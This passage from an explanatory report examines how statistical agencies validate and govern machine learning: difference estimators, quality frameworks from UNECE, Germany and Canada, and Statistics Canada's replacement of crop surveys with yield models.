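They expect error rates to be stable because the category often causes the features the model reads, as a disease causes symptoms, and this link should hold between consecutive months or quarters. That is plausible for solar panels in aerial photographs but less so for the wording of websites over several years. When the link does not hold, as in the last row, the confusion-matrix correction gives a false fall of 5.9%, larger than the fall in the uncorrected count.

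### The difference estimator

The difference estimator needs no assumption about error rates. The agency takes the model's total, has specialists check a random sample of records, and adjusts the total by the errors they find:

estimated total = sum over all firms of ŷᵢ + sum over checked firms of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / πᵢ

Here ŷᵢ is 1 if the model classifies firm i as having a webshop, yᵢ is 1 if the specialists do, and πᵢ is the firm's chance of being checked. With 400 checks among 10,000 firms, that chance is 0.04 and each checked firm represents 25. On average, the specialists should find 4 firms whose webshops the model missed and 18 firms that it wrongly classified as having one. With those counts, the estimate is 1,350 + 25 × 4 − 25 × 18 = 1,000.

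A particular sample will not match these numbers exactly. One with 5 misses and 15 false additions, for example, would give an estimate of 1,100. The difference yᵢ − ŷᵢ is +1 for 1% of firms, −1 for 4.5% and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.232. The standard error of the total, which measures the typical error, is then 10,000 × 0.232 / √400, or about 116 firms. If the agency instead ignored the model and estimated the total from the share of webshops among the 400 checked firms, the standard error would be 150. It would need to check about 670 firms to reach 116 without the model.

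Survey statisticians call this approach model-assisted estimation. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) sets out the theory for any prediction method. The random draw alone makes the result valid, and the model improves its precision. This is the compromise between Hansen's camp and the modellers, with a neural network replacing the old regression line. A bad model can still reduce precision. For example, classifying each firm by coin toss would leave the estimate right on average but raise the standard error to about 290, much worse than using no model. A newer variant, PPI++, guards against this by giving the predictions a weight chosen to reduce the noise. The best weight for the webshop model is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error from 116 to about 100.

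The agency can reduce the standard error further by checking a larger share of the firms that the model counts, because the model is wrong about a third of those and only about 1% of the rest. If specialists checked about 163 of the 1,350 counted firms and 237 of the others, with a separate πᵢ for each group, the standard error would fall to about 78 for the same amount of work.

These gains hold for the national total but shrink quickly in the detailed tables that users want. For example, in a region with 500 firms, 50 of them with webshops, the model would count about 67. A simple national check would include about 20 of the region's firms, and a correction based on those would have a standard error of about 26, so the biased figure is usually closer to the truth than the corrected one. Scholtus and van Delden note more generally that correcting the bias can greatly inflate the standard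 error when the test set is small. An agency could instead scale every region down by the national correction, but it would have to assume that the model makes the same mistakes everywhere.

### What the check sample must be like

The sample has to be random and include records on which the model was confident. Agencies cannot use the low-scoring cases they already send to human coders as this sample, because those cases would never include a firm that the model mislabeled with a score of 0.99.

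The specialists' labels also have to be correct. The council-meeting study argues that its reported accuracy is a lower bound, because its human annotators' errors make the model look worse than it is. This is true if the annotators and the model err independently. If they share the office's habitual mistakes, which was the flaw in the first test of the BLS autocoder, those mistakes stay in the total.

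The model must also not have trained on the checked records. If it had memorised the 400 checked firms, the specialists would find no errors among them, the correction would be zero, and the agency would publish 1,350. If labelled records are too scarce to set some aside, the agency can use cross-fitting. It splits the checked firms into two halves, trains a model on each half and uses each model to predict the other half. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) shows that the cross-fitted estimate is exactly right on average, however poor the model, if each record is drawn into the sample independently of the others. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* works out the further conditions needed under other sampling designs.

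### Checking in every production cycle

A test before launch covers only the data available at that time. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecasting system by the forecasts it has actually issued, each compared with an outcome that came later. He called this the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential". An agency that follows it repeats the same steps in every production cycle. Staff freeze the model and run it on the new data. They draw a random sample, and specialists code it without seeing the codes the model assigned. Staff then correct the total and record the error rates. They add the checked records to the training data only after these steps, so that the model is not tested on records it was trained on.

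Drift is hard to detect from a single cycle. A simple random sample of 400 firms contains about 40 with webshops. The model would find about 36 of them at its old rate and 34 after drifting to 85%, but chance alone moves that number by about two. Over ten cycles, the expected numbers are 360 and 340, with a chance variation of about six, so the decline becomes visible. The difference estimator corrects each total with that cycle's own errors, so it accounts for drift even before anyone notices it.

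Correcting the total with a fresh sample of 400 firms each year makes growth rates noisy. The change between two corrected totals has a standard error of about 164 firms, which would hide the true rise of 100. One remedy is to check many of the same firms again the next year. Since few firms gain or lose a webshop in a year, and the model often repeats its mistakes, much of the sampling error cancels. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, examined the choice between fresh and repeated samples at Statistics Norway, for a fallible classifier that covers the whole population and an accurate one that covers a random sample. Staff would have to keep the repeated firms out of the training data for as long as those firms were used as a check.

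This checking is expensive. Among the Dutch researchers, Meertens and colleagues consider annotating new records in every period infeasible in practice, and Scholtus and colleagues want to avoid audit samples where possible. They suggest comparing the business register with a second, independent source, such as a text model that reads company websites, and estimating the errors of both from their disagreements. This could make human checks less frequent, but it works only if the two sources err independently, and an agency cannot confirm that without some records whose true code it knows.

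The model's output alone cannot show whether the number of webshops or the model's accuracy has changed. A count of 1,300 could equally mean that the number of webshops fell to 941 and the model works as before, or that there are 1,000 webshops and the model has started to miss more of them. Monitoring the inputs may alert staff that something has changed, but to find out which explanation is right, somebody has to check whether firms in a random sample have a webshop.

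## What tests must a method pass before it enters production?

An agency can find out how far off each total is by checking a random sample in every production cycle, but it has to decide whether to use a model before the first cycle starts. UNECE's 2021 book includes a set of criteria for that decision, called the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms. Statisticians from Australia, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wrote most of it during an international machine learning project that grew from about ten participants to more than 120.

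Older quality codes mainly concern published figures, while machine learning usually produces something earlier in the process, such as a classification code or a value for a missing answer. *A quality framework for statistical algorithms*, the journal version of the framework, says the framework therefore complements the older codes. It covers traditional methods as well as machine learning, so an office can put a model and the method it would replace through the same tests.

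### The five dimensions

An office testing a method's accuracy has to decide which true values the results should be close to. UNECE lists three possibilities: the individual records, the spread of values across the population, and the published total or average. For example, if some people do not report their income, filling each gap with the average income of similar people may keep the error for each person small. But it hides the poorest and the richest among them, so a poverty rate based on the result will probably be too low. Accuracy for individual records can also conflict with accuracy for totals, as the Dutch cybercrime models showed.

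The records the office sets aside for testing must resemble those the model will process in production. UNECE's example of a mismatch is a model trained only on women and then used to predict men's incomes. The office must also report how uncertain the result is. Many traditional methods have a formula for this. If a machine learning method has none, staff can draw many random samples from their data, repeat the calculation on each and measure how much the results vary.

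Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to a prediction, not just how the algorithm works in general. UNECE describes a system that seemed to predict the risk of pneumonia from X-ray images but had only learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine. Doctors used portable machines for patients in critical condition, so the type of machine indicated which patients were very ill. Staff can look for such faults by changing one input at a time. If a model codes a worker who cut a finger while "chopping" as a cook, but codes the same worker as a sculptor when the word is changed to "carving", staff know that this word decided the code. They can also shuffle one variable's values among the records and check whether the model's errors increase, which would show that it relies on that variable.

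Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, warn that explanation tools only approximate a model and that two of them can give conflicting explanations of the same model. An office can use these tools to catch a model that gives correct results for the wrong reasons, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the model's reasons are good.

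Timeliness normally means the time between the period a figure describes and its publication. UNECE adds the time it takes to build and run a method. An agency with years of coded answers can build an autocoder quickly, but one that must first label its training data may lose the time it hoped to save. Offices should also count the time it takes to set up computer systems and retrain the model.

UNECE proposes two tests of cost-effectiveness. The first is accuracy divided by running cost, and the second is whether the savings will repay the set-up costs within a period such as five years. Both can favour a bad model. Suppose clerks code 90% of answers correctly for €400,000 a year, and a model codes 60% correctly for €50,000. The model does better on the first test, with 12 percentage points of accuracy per €10,000 against the clerks' 2.25. If it cost €600,000 to set up, it would also pass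 the second, because the savings would repay that in less than two years. Yet no agency should publish figures based on a model that gets 40% of answers wrong. The cost tests are therefore useful only for comparing methods that are already accurate enough, and UNECE leaves it to each office to decide what is enough.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

Reproducibility, the remaining dimension, has three levels, which differ in whether the data or the method changes.

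| Level | Data | Method | What the office must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods reproducibility | Same | Same | Exact input data, code, software versions, the trained model, the settings of any random steps, logs |
| Results reproducibility | New | Same | The trained model, the rules for drawing and coding records, earlier error rates |
| Inferential reproducibility | Same | Different | Input data, the assumptions behind the chosen method, the results of the alternatives and the reasons for any differences |

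UNECE treats methods reproducibility as the minimum. Statistics Canada's 2021 framework for machine learning gave practical instructions for achieving it. Staff had to store the code, the software versions, the exact input data and all the relevant results and logs in one bundle. A colleague had to be able to regenerate everything by running a single master program, with no manual steps, because nobody can be sure of repeating those exactly. Random steps, such as choosing which records to train on, also change the result unless staff fix them in advance.

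Academic journals increasingly ask authors to publish their data and code, but agencies cannot publish confidential microdata. UNECE therefore proposes that a colleague from outside the original team rerun the work in-house, and that the agency publish the outcome where possible. The public still has to trust that colleague's check. A successful rerun also doesn't measure quality, because a model that miscodes a tenth of all answers will miscode the same tenth again.

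For inferential reproducibility, staff analyse the same data with a few other suitable methods. The results need not be identical, but the office should be able to explain any real difference. Even small modelling choices can change the results. Schenk and Kern trained four random forests on German labour market records to predict which newly unemployed people would stay unemployed for more than a year. The forests differed only in the number of trees and in how finely each tree divided the data. Each forest flagged the quarter of job seekers with the highest risk, but the four lists differed noticeably, and the lowest agreement between any two forests was on non-German job seekers. An agency that compared only the totals would have missed these differences, because every forest flagged the same number of people.

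UNECE leaves out results reproducibility because an agency cannot feasibly collect new data just to confirm a finding. Schenk and Kern disagree because a model in production constantly processes new data, and whether it still works on them is a question of results reproducibility. UNECE's objection is reasonable for a large survey, which nobody will run twice. But Schenk and Kern have the better case for models, because an agency that checks a fresh random sample in each cycle already has the new data it needs.

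### Germany's binding version

Germany's statistical offices have made UNECE's list mandatory. Saidani and Dumpert write in *Quality dimensions of machine learning in official statistics* that the European code's principles on statistical processes are too abstract to guide work on a model, and that its principles on published statistics are too remote from the intermediate results that models produce. They adopted UNECE's five dimensions, which Dumpert had helped to write, and added robustness.

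A robust model's results stay stable and useful when conditions change slightly, for instance because the data contain outliers, the population drifts or staff choose different settings. Ideally, an office would test whether the published totals stay stable. Saidani and Dumpert consider this very difficult, because the data pass through many tools between the model and publication. They recommend instead simulating bad conditions and checking whether the model's accuracy scores stay stable.

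An office that monitors only a model's accuracy on individual records can miss the errors that matter most to users. Retraining the Dutch cybercrime model barely changed its accuracy on individual reports but made its estimated total much less accurate, so the model would have looked stable to such an office.

According to Dumpert, the six dimensions are now binding on German official statistics, as are more detailed guidelines for machine learning projects. He quotes two of these guidelines, under which staff must document their method and why they chose it, and define which results their robustness analysis covers. The two guidelines require staff to do the analysis and record it, but set no minimum score. An auditor could establish that an office had skipped the robustness analysis, but would need another standard to decide that the model was not robust enough. Saidani and Dumpert had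 planned to add numerical indicators and standard documentation later.

### Statistics Canada's checklist and review

Statistics Canada's framework had four themes. Respect for people covered value to Canadians, prevention of harm, fairness and accountability. Respect for data covered privacy, security and confidentiality. Sound methods covered the quality of the training data, valid conclusions from it, rigorous modelling and explainability. Sound application covered transparency and reproducibility. The framework had headings for harm and fairness but, unlike UNECE's list, none for speed and cost. The agency also required a named person to be responsible for each model from development to production.

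*Responsible use of machine learning at Statistics Canada* (Bosa and Beaucage, 2021) describes how a project moved through review. The team first built a prototype and discussed it informally with other data scientists. As the model approached production, the team assessed its own work with a checklist that turned the guidelines into questions. Two groups that had not worked on the model then examined it. The agency's Data Ethics Secretariat looked at people and data, and data science experts looked at methods and application. They sent their report to the project manager. Finally, the team presented the project to a scientific committee, which recommended for or against production.

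Peer review was compulsory before a prototype could enter production. The review was stronger on statistics than on ethics because the final committee's expertise was in the two technical themes. Bosa and Beaucage do not report how many projects the review stopped or changed, so its strictness is hard to judge. Statistics Canada has since archived the framework, keeping the text for reference but no longer updating it.

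### Does machine learning need its own ethics rules?

Several bodies have written ethical guidance as well as quality rules. UNECE's *Responsible AI for official statistics framework* sets out principles such as fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, with guidelines and examples. The UK Statistics Authority developed *Ethical considerations in the use of Machine Learning* through work with an international UNECE group, to meet a need for more applied guidance.

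Dumpert tested whether Germany needs something similar. He collected the goals in the Canadian, British and UNECE documents, turned each into its opposite and grouped the results into six risks. He then looked for existing rules that deal with each risk.

| Risk | Existing rules in Germany |
|---|---|
| Incorrect statistics | Quality rules on sound methods and accurate results |
| Profiling of citizens | The 1983 census ruling and the Federal Statistics Act |
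| Nobody answers for what an algorithm does | Constitutional and data protection law; quality rules on who decides on methods |
| Leaks of confidential data | German and European statistics law; quality rules on confidentiality |
| Stronger bias against small groups | Quality rules on accuracy for subgroups |
| High energy and water use | No comprehensive rule |

He also argues that an office's own ethics code could never outrank the law. With few exceptions, German official statistics require a law, so parliament has already weighed the ethical questions in passing it.

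The point about rank is correct, but a code can still be useful because it can add detail where the law is general. Germany's quality guidelines for machine learning do this. Dumpert counts them among the "existing" rules he relies on, but German statisticians wrote them because the older rules were too vague. Germany therefore also has binding rules specific to machine learning, though it calls them quality guidelines. Its approach differs less in practice from Canada's than the dispute suggests, and Dumpert needed the separate ethics documents to draw up his list of risks.

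He limits his conclusion to machine learning applied to data in statistical production, leaving out generative AI that summarises, drafts or translates text. He also makes it conditional on strict application of the rules. A country without Germany's constitutional case law or binding guidelines could not simply adopt his conclusion.

Dumpert is right about the gap on energy and water, but separate guidance does not necessarily fill it. Statistics Canada's framework had a guideline on energy use, under reproducibility, and its examples were to print less and to optimise computer processing. Dumpert is most critical of offices that use a model with a large footprint when a more sustainable method would do almost as well. His criticism suggests a more useful rule, which is that an office could test for this whenever it compares methods.

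### The case for fairness

The row on bias is probably the weakest in Dumpert's table. Schenk and Kern, whose work Germany's Federal Statistical Office partly funded, argue that fairness should be a quality dimension of its own. For a statistical agency, they take fairness mainly to mean that a model should not make many more mistakes about some groups than about others. Saidani and Dumpert instead treat fairness as relevant to all six dimensions, and recommend checking whether a model's simple totals for important subgroups are too high or too low.

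Schenk and Kern's best evidence comes from the same unemployment records. For each year, they trained a new model and tested it on the following year's data. The gap between non-Germans and Germans in the share of long-term unemployed people whom the model missed grew considerably over time, but an office that watched only the overall score would not have noticed because that score barely changed.

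They also divided job seekers into 48 groups by citizenship, gender, age and region. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of long-term unemployed people the model identified and the share of everyone else it correctly left out. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.667 overall, but its scores for the groups ranged from 0.417 to 0.8.

Some of that spread is noise, as they acknowledge. In a group of 50 people with ten long-term unemployed, the score has a standard error of about 0.08. If all 48 groups were that small and the model worked equally well for each, chance alone would typically produce scores from about 0.48 to 0.85. Nearly all the groups had more than 50 people, so chance would produce a smaller spread, but the lowest score does not prove that the model is worse than guessing for any group.

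An agency could find these differences without a seventh dimension if it reported accuracy for every group it publishes figures on. Other faults occur before any records reach the model. Schenk and Kern give the example of linking two data sources by name, which is harder when a foreign name has several spellings in the agency's alphabet, or when a person uses a Western first name in one source and the original name in the other. Outlier-detection software can likewise remove members of a small group only because they are unusual. Accuracy scores on the remaining records would not reveal these losses.

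Schenk and Kern therefore suggest that agencies count how many records from each group they lose at each step and tell users when the losses are large. This is the strongest reason to give fairness its own place in the rules, because an accuracy test does not require that count. Staff still have to choose which groups to examine, which is partly a legal and ethical decision. Schenk, Kern and Kreuter (2025) repeated the case for a separate fairness dimension in a book chapter.

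### Five gaps in the rules

Whether agencies file them under quality or ethics, the rules need more detail in five areas.

The first test is documentation of the training data. An agency can describe answers that its own staff coded, but if it starts from a model that someone else trained, as BLS did with its transformer, it may know little about the text used to train that model. It can ask for documentation in the purchase contract, and otherwise has to record what it does not know.

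Agencies also need to be more open about where they use algorithms in production. Users should be able to find out which steps software carries out, which scores lead to human review and how staff correct the output. Agencies need firmer validation rules too, requiring tests in every cycle and for separate groups, not just once before launch.

Uncertainty is harder to assess, because a margin of error that reflects only the random draw of the sample leaves out the model's mistakes. An agency that cannot separate the two sources of error should say so. Finally, agencies must keep old versions of their models so that they can reproduce past figures and measure what an update changed. This is manageable for a model stored on an agency's own computers but much harder for a language model that an outside company runs and can replace.

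### What offices have in place

The best evidence on practice comes from AIML4OS's *WP4 Survey 1 Results*. AIML4OS is a four-year project, begun in April 2024, in which 16 countries are building shared AI tools and guidance for European statistical offices. Twenty-nine institutions answered the survey, including some outside the EU, such as those of Canada and Turkey, and 26 of the 29 used machine learning.

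Only ten of the 26 offices had rules specific to machine learning. Of the other 16, ten were discussing introducing them and three had no plans to. The ten offices with rules meant different things by the term. Four mentioned data protection, four mentioned quality frameworks, and three described roles or bodies that oversee projects, such as a working group that reviews planned uses. Offices without such rules still have to follow general law and their ordinary quality codes. Dumpert thinks these could be enough if they are as strict as Germany's.

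Budget was a much bigger obstacle for the respondents than a lack of frameworks. Nine said that their budget severely limited their use of machine learning, and four said that it prevented use. Ten said that a lack of frameworks did not limit their use at all, and eight said that it did so only slightly. Half said that resistance among colleagues did not limit them.

Skills were a more serious weakness. Of the 26 institutions, 23 said they needed to improve at putting models into production and running them there. Two reported enough expertise in monitoring models, and one reported enough in governing them. An office needs these skills to store versions, rerun old results and notice drift. The survey had one respondent per institution, usually a manager or a statistician, and AIML4OS suspects that some described their own knowledge instead of their employer's.

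Staff numbers also limit how agencies can review a method. Half of the 24 institutions that gave a figure had ten data scientists or fewer. An office with so few would struggle to staff a review like Canada's, which needs experts who had no part in building the model.

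## When have agencies let a model or a new data source replace a survey, and when have they refused?

An autocoder takes over the work of clerks, but the agency still asks people questions. Some agencies have gone further and replaced survey questions with a model or an outside data source. This is a bigger step because they stop collecting the answers they would need to check the replacement. Statistics Canada has done this with its crop surveys, and the case is unusually well documented.

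### The model that replaced the September survey

Statistics Canada used to survey farmers six times a year, and three of those surveys asked about yield, the harvest per acre. In July and September farmers estimated their yields, and in November, with most of the harvest in, they reported their actual yields. According to *The Potential Use of Remote Sensing to Produce Field Crop Statistics*, the agency wanted to spare farmers the September phone call, but only if a model could produce accurate enough estimates.

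The model predicts the November figure from information available at the end of August. Reichert, Bédard and colleagues (2016), in *Crop Yield Modelling Using Remote Sensing, Agroclimatic Data and Statistical Survey Data*, describe its three sources. The first is satellite images. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so staff can measure plant health with an index:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

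A field that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 10% of red light scores 0.67, while a dry field that reflects 30% and 20% scores 0.2. The second source is data from 416 weather stations, and the third is the yields farmers estimated in July.

Together these give 80 possible predictors, but the agency has only about 29 years of data. It therefore uses LASSO, which penalises large weights and shrinks those of less useful predictors to zero, and keeps at most five predictors. A second regression then estimates the final weights in a way that limits the influence of unusual years. The model is a modest form of machine learning, because the computer chooses the predictors but anyone can read the resulting formula.

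Staff run the model for each agricultural region and combine the results using the crop areas that farmers report in June. The model needs the June survey for areas, the July survey as an input and the November survey for training. The September survey was the easiest to drop because the model did not depend on it.

### Was it as good as asking farmers?

Reichert and colleagues compared the model and the September survey with the November survey for every year from 1987 to 2015. Neither was consistently closer for any crop. The September survey was too low more often, while the model's worst errors were larger. They do not say whether they left each test year out when they fitted the model. If they did not, the comparison makes the model look more accurate than it is.

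The 2015 results are better evidence, because Statistics Canada published the model's estimates that September, before the November survey. It also ran the September survey one last time. The table shows the percentage difference between each estimate and the November yield.

| Crop | Model | September survey |
|---|---|---|
| Canola | −17.3 | −18.3 |
| Spring wheat | −8.0 | −5.5 |
| Barley | −11.0 | −8.0 |
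| Lentils | −17.3 | −10.5 |
| Dry peas | −10.0 | −2.1 |
| Corn | −4.0 | −8.9 |
| Soybeans | −0.5 | −5.1 |
| Average size of the error, all 15 crops | 8.9 | 8.4 |

The model and the survey were each closer for seven crops, and they tied on durum wheat. Frédéric Bédard, who worked on the model, had put its average deviation from the November survey at 5%, according to The Western Producer's *Model-based forecasting debuts*. In the model's first public test, both it and the survey deviated by more than that.

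Statistics Canada replaced its September survey of farmers with a model in 2016. This ended more than 9,000 phone interviews (conference volume *Special Topic Session (STS)*, 2019) and saved about $150,000 (Nkwimi Tchahou, Mohl and colleagues, *The Evolution of the Use of Satellite and Administrative Data*, 2022). The savings were less than $17 an interview, so sparing farmers and publishing three weeks earlier probably mattered more. The agency judged the model by whether it was about as good as the survey, though neither predicted canola well that year.

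The agency requires at least 12 years of survey data for a region, and it withholds a provincial figure if regions without a usable estimate make up more than 10% of the crop's area. It also withholds any figure whose coefficient of variation (the standard error as a percentage of the estimate) is above 10%. Reichert and colleagues equate this limit with a gap of up to 25% from the November yield. In 2015, these rules excluded four of 19 crops: chick peas, coloured beans, white beans and sunflower seed.

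Statistics Canada's field crop model covers Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Ontario and Quebec, which have about 98% of Canada's farmland. For the other five provinces, the agency bases its August estimates on the average yield of the last three years, according to *Model-based principal field crop estimates, August 2025* (2025).

### Insurance records in place of the July survey

The first model could not replace the July survey because it used the survey's answers. Statistics Canada's *An Integrated Crop Yield Model Using Remote Sensing, Agroclimatic Data and Crop Insurance Data* describes a second version, for which the agency obtained records from Manitoba's crop insurer. Insured farmers report which crop they have planted on each parcel of land and, after the harvest, how much it yielded. The new model learns from the previous ten seasons how these yields relate to satellite and weather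 readings, then predicts the current year's yield for each parcel.

A satellite reading cannot be assigned to one crop if a parcel contains several. The agency therefore uses only parcels with at least 145 acres of a single crop, which in Manitoba excludes about two-thirds of the parcels and half the sown area. Small fields often yield less, by about 12% for barley, and staff adjust the estimate using past ratios. They don't adjust for uninsured land, which is about 3% of the canola area but 15% of the winter wheat area. If farmers who skip insurance get different yields, the estimate will be biased.

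The table shows the average size, in percent, of the gap between each estimate and the yields reported to the insurer. The model's figures cover 2010 to 2018, but the September survey's stop in 2015.

| Crop in Manitoba | July survey | July model | September survey | September model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canola | 13.2 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| Red spring wheat | 12.6 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Soybeans | 11.2 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 11.9 |
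| Barley | 12.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| Dry peas | 12.9 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| Winter wheat | 6.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 9.7 |

Statistics Canada concluded that the model compared favourably with both surveys. This was true in July, when the model was closer for 15 of the 19 crops that had both figures. In September it was closer for only three of 12, though these included canola and red spring wheat, two of the province's largest crops. Farmers' estimates became much more accurate between July and September, probably because by then farmers could see the crop or had started to harvest it. The model's estimates hardly improved. On this evidence the July survey was safer to drop, but the agency had dropped the September survey first.

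The comparison also slightly favours the model, because it was trained to predict the insurer's figures, while the surveys covered uninsured farms too.

One of the new version's publication rules can miss large errors. The agency withholds a figure if its coefficient of variation is above 35%, but the coefficient is based on the model's estimate of its own errors, so it can be small when the model is badly wrong. For lentils, a rare crop in Manitoba, the July model's coefficient averaged 19%, but its estimates were off by 111% on average. Another rule, which requires at least 50 parcels in the historical data, may catch such cases.

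Statistics Canada introduced this version in Manitoba in July 2019. By 2022 the agency was also using it in Saskatchewan, and it kept the first version elsewhere until it had enough years of insurance data. Modelled estimates have replaced the July survey's yield questions in all five provinces since 2020.

The insurers can stop sharing their records, so the agency has to keep negotiating with them. As an incentive, it gives them its own estimates for individual fields during the season. These estimates come from satellites and the insurers' data, not from confidential survey answers. Even so, a statistical agency is passing information about individual farms to the bodies that insure them, and a flow in that direction is what worried the German judges in 1983. Nkwimi Tchahou and colleagues warn that farm-level estimates can be less reliable. An error that cancels out in a provincial total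 could still harm a farmer if an insurer acted on it. They do not say in their talk what insurers may do with the estimates.

### A drought and a bumper crop

Nkwimi Tchahou and colleagues say the model struggles in extreme cases such as the severe drought that hit the Prairies in 2021, but they do not give the size of the error. This is consistent with the historical check, which had already shown that the model's worst errors were larger than the survey's. Farmers can report the damage they see in their fields, but the model was fitted mostly to ordinary years and had few disasters to learn from. The method for limiting the influence of unusual years may make this worse.

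Grain traders were cautious about the model from the start. In 2015 the analyst Jerry Klassen expected them to use it together with the survey, according to Country Guide's *StatsCan raises wheat, canola estimates with new model*. A year later they had only the model, and Manitoba Co-operator's *Grain trade still wary of satellite-based StatsCan estimates* (2016) reported that they were still skeptical of it.

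Many in the industry thought that Statistics Canada's model-based crop estimates of September 2025 were too low, according to The Western Producer's *StatCan stands by its model-based crop forecast* (2025). Peter Watts, who runs a malting barley centre, said the model seemed to have missed the benefit of widespread rain in late July. John Seay, head of the agency's crop reporting unit, answered that the satellite maps had picked up the improvement in August. He added that people had second-guessed the old surveys too, and that farmers' yields for the big crops seemed to match what the provinces were reporting.

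Later figures support the critics, at least for the largest crops. The model estimated the 2025 canola harvest at 20.0 million tonnes, which the agency has since revised to 22.2 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian wheat production drops, canola output flat, StatCan says* (2026). The changes reported in that article also imply at least 29.5 million tonnes of spring wheat, compared with the model's 26.6 million, and at least 7.2 million tonnes of durum, compared with 6.5 million. All three estimates were about 10% too low. Some of the gap may come from revised crop areas rather than yields.

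This also distorts growth rates, because the agency compares each modelled harvest with the previous year's final figure. It reported that canola production would rise by 4.1% in 2025, but with the revised harvest the rise was about 16%. The error is not easy to correct because it varies. The canola yield estimate was 17% too low in 2015, while the model's September estimates for Manitoba were only 3% too low on average.

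### What became of AgZero

The crop model became part of a programme that Statistics Canada launched in April 2019 to replace farm surveys with administrative records, satellite data and machine learning. The programme aimed to reduce the burden on farmers "to as close to zero as possible by 2026", according to Statistics Canada's *AgZero*. In 2022 the agency was also developing a machine learning method to estimate what farmers intended to plant, so that it could drop another survey, according to The Western Producer's *StatsCan mulls ending farmer surveys in 2026* (2022).

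Statistics Canada still surveys farmers at the end of 2026. Its June crop survey included about 25,000 farms, according to *Principal field crop areas, June 2026* (2026). The agency still asks farmers what they intend to plant, but it has moved the question from March to December, according to its *2026 Field Crop Survey* (2026). It also kept a compulsory survey of farm finances and the 2026 farm census, though administrative data replaced some of the census questions.

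Statistics Canada now runs three crop surveys instead of six, in June, November and December. It has replaced the others with models, according to its *Field Crop Reporting Series* page. The page still lists a modelled July harvest estimate, but that estimate may have ended, since BNN Bloomberg called the September 2026 release the year's first crop production report.

Seay said in 2025 that the agency had no plans to replace the November survey with a model, because government and industry both wanted to keep it. The agency also needs the survey to check the first model and the published estimates. It found the 2025 errors only because it went back and asked 27,200 farmers. Insurance records could do some of this checking, but they leave out uninsured land and depend on the insurers' cooperation.

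### Shop tills as a source

Statistics Canada also publishes sales by type of product. Large retailers' scanner data, which records each sale at the till, could replace many survey questions. But each retailer uses its own product descriptions, and there are millions of them. The agency used to match these descriptions to its standard product categories with a dictionary, and staff coded the ones the dictionary missed. Now a machine learning model classifies all the descriptions, and the agency adds up the sales in each category for each area, according to its list of data science projects.

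The agency says this has given it accurate, detailed data with more automation and less work for retailers, but it gives no accuracy figures. Even if most codes were correct, the sales figures could be far off if the model put one bestseller in the wrong category. The agency would do better to weight products by their sales when it samples them for checking.

Scanner data have an advantage over satellite images because they record what the agency wants to measure. A satellite records how green a field is, and a model is needed to estimate the harvest from that. With scanner data, machine learning is needed only for coding, the task agencies have the most experience with.

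### Statistics Netherlands tries deep learning

Some trials have ended with the old method still in place. In *Deep learning for time series forecasting and nowcasting*, Ouwehand, Krieg and Willems (2024) tested whether neural networks could improve on the classical models that Statistics Netherlands uses for monthly and quarterly series. One use is nowcasting, or estimating a figure for a period before its data have arrived.

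The classical models assume that a series consists of parts such as a trend, a seasonal pattern and noise. A neural network learns to predict the next value from past ones without anyone specifying these parts. The team tried a plain dense network, a recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory designed for sequences) and Neural Prophet, a package from Facebook. The test data were three artificial series, a well-known airline series, Dutch household consumption and Dutch GDP. For GDP, the networks also received nine related indicators, including job vacancies and consumer confidence.

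The table shows the average error in percent on periods the team held back. A dash means the paper doesn't report that result.

| Method | Airline series, 24 months | GDP, 8 quarters to early 2020 | GDP, 16 quarters to early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (classical) | 3.06 | 0.81 | – |
| Structural model (classical) | 4.32 | 0.43 | – |
| Dense network | 2.71 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| LSTM | – | 0.55 | 0.18 |

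On the first two tests, the best network was at most slightly better than the best classical model, and reaching that result took a lot of trial and error. Ouwehand and colleagues say that the eight-quarter test does not clearly favour any method. The last column includes the pandemic, when GDP fell in a way that past values could not predict. The LSTM did very well in that column, apparently because it made better use of the related indicators.

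The paper concludes from this that deep learning may add value for difficult, volatile series. The evidence is thin, because the 16-quarter test compared two networks and reports no results for a classical model. A classical model with the same nine indicators might also have predicted the fall.

The networks were also unstable. Training starts from random weights, so the same network trained twice on the same artificial series gave a typical error of 0.014 once and 0.0055 the other time. The plain recurrent network often learned to predict a straight line, and the team dropped it. For the artificial series, the team trained each network several times and reported the run with the smallest error. This makes the networks look better than they would in production, where nobody yet knows which run is right. The later networks, for the airline series and GDP, gave similar predictions across 25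 runs.

Most of a statistical office's series are short, while neural networks usually need many examples. The GDP models had 45 quarters to learn from in the first test. Most of these networks also do not estimate the seasonal pattern separately, so staff cannot inspect it or publish a seasonally adjusted figure from the network alone. The conclusion was that the networks matched classical methods on single series but took more effort, and that more research was needed. This gave the office no reason to switch, though it was not a formal refusal.

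Statistics Canada got a similar result when it tried to nowcast the value of building permits and other indicators. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, did worse with external data than two more traditional forecasting models.

### Projects that stayed experimental

In 2021 most AI projects at Statistics Netherlands were still research or experimental statistics, which are figures published while the method is being tested (Braaksma and Offermans, 2021, *Statistics Netherlands and AI*). Braaksma and Offermans named automated coding as the exception.

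One project measured the share of green space in a district of The Hague from aerial photographs. A simple filter on infrared images worked slightly better than neural networks on ordinary ones. The measured share rose from 17% in 2017 to 23% in 2018, but part of that rise was false, because 2018 had a very hot summer and the method did not handle withered plants properly. An office that published such a series could mistake the effects of weather for a change in the city's green space.

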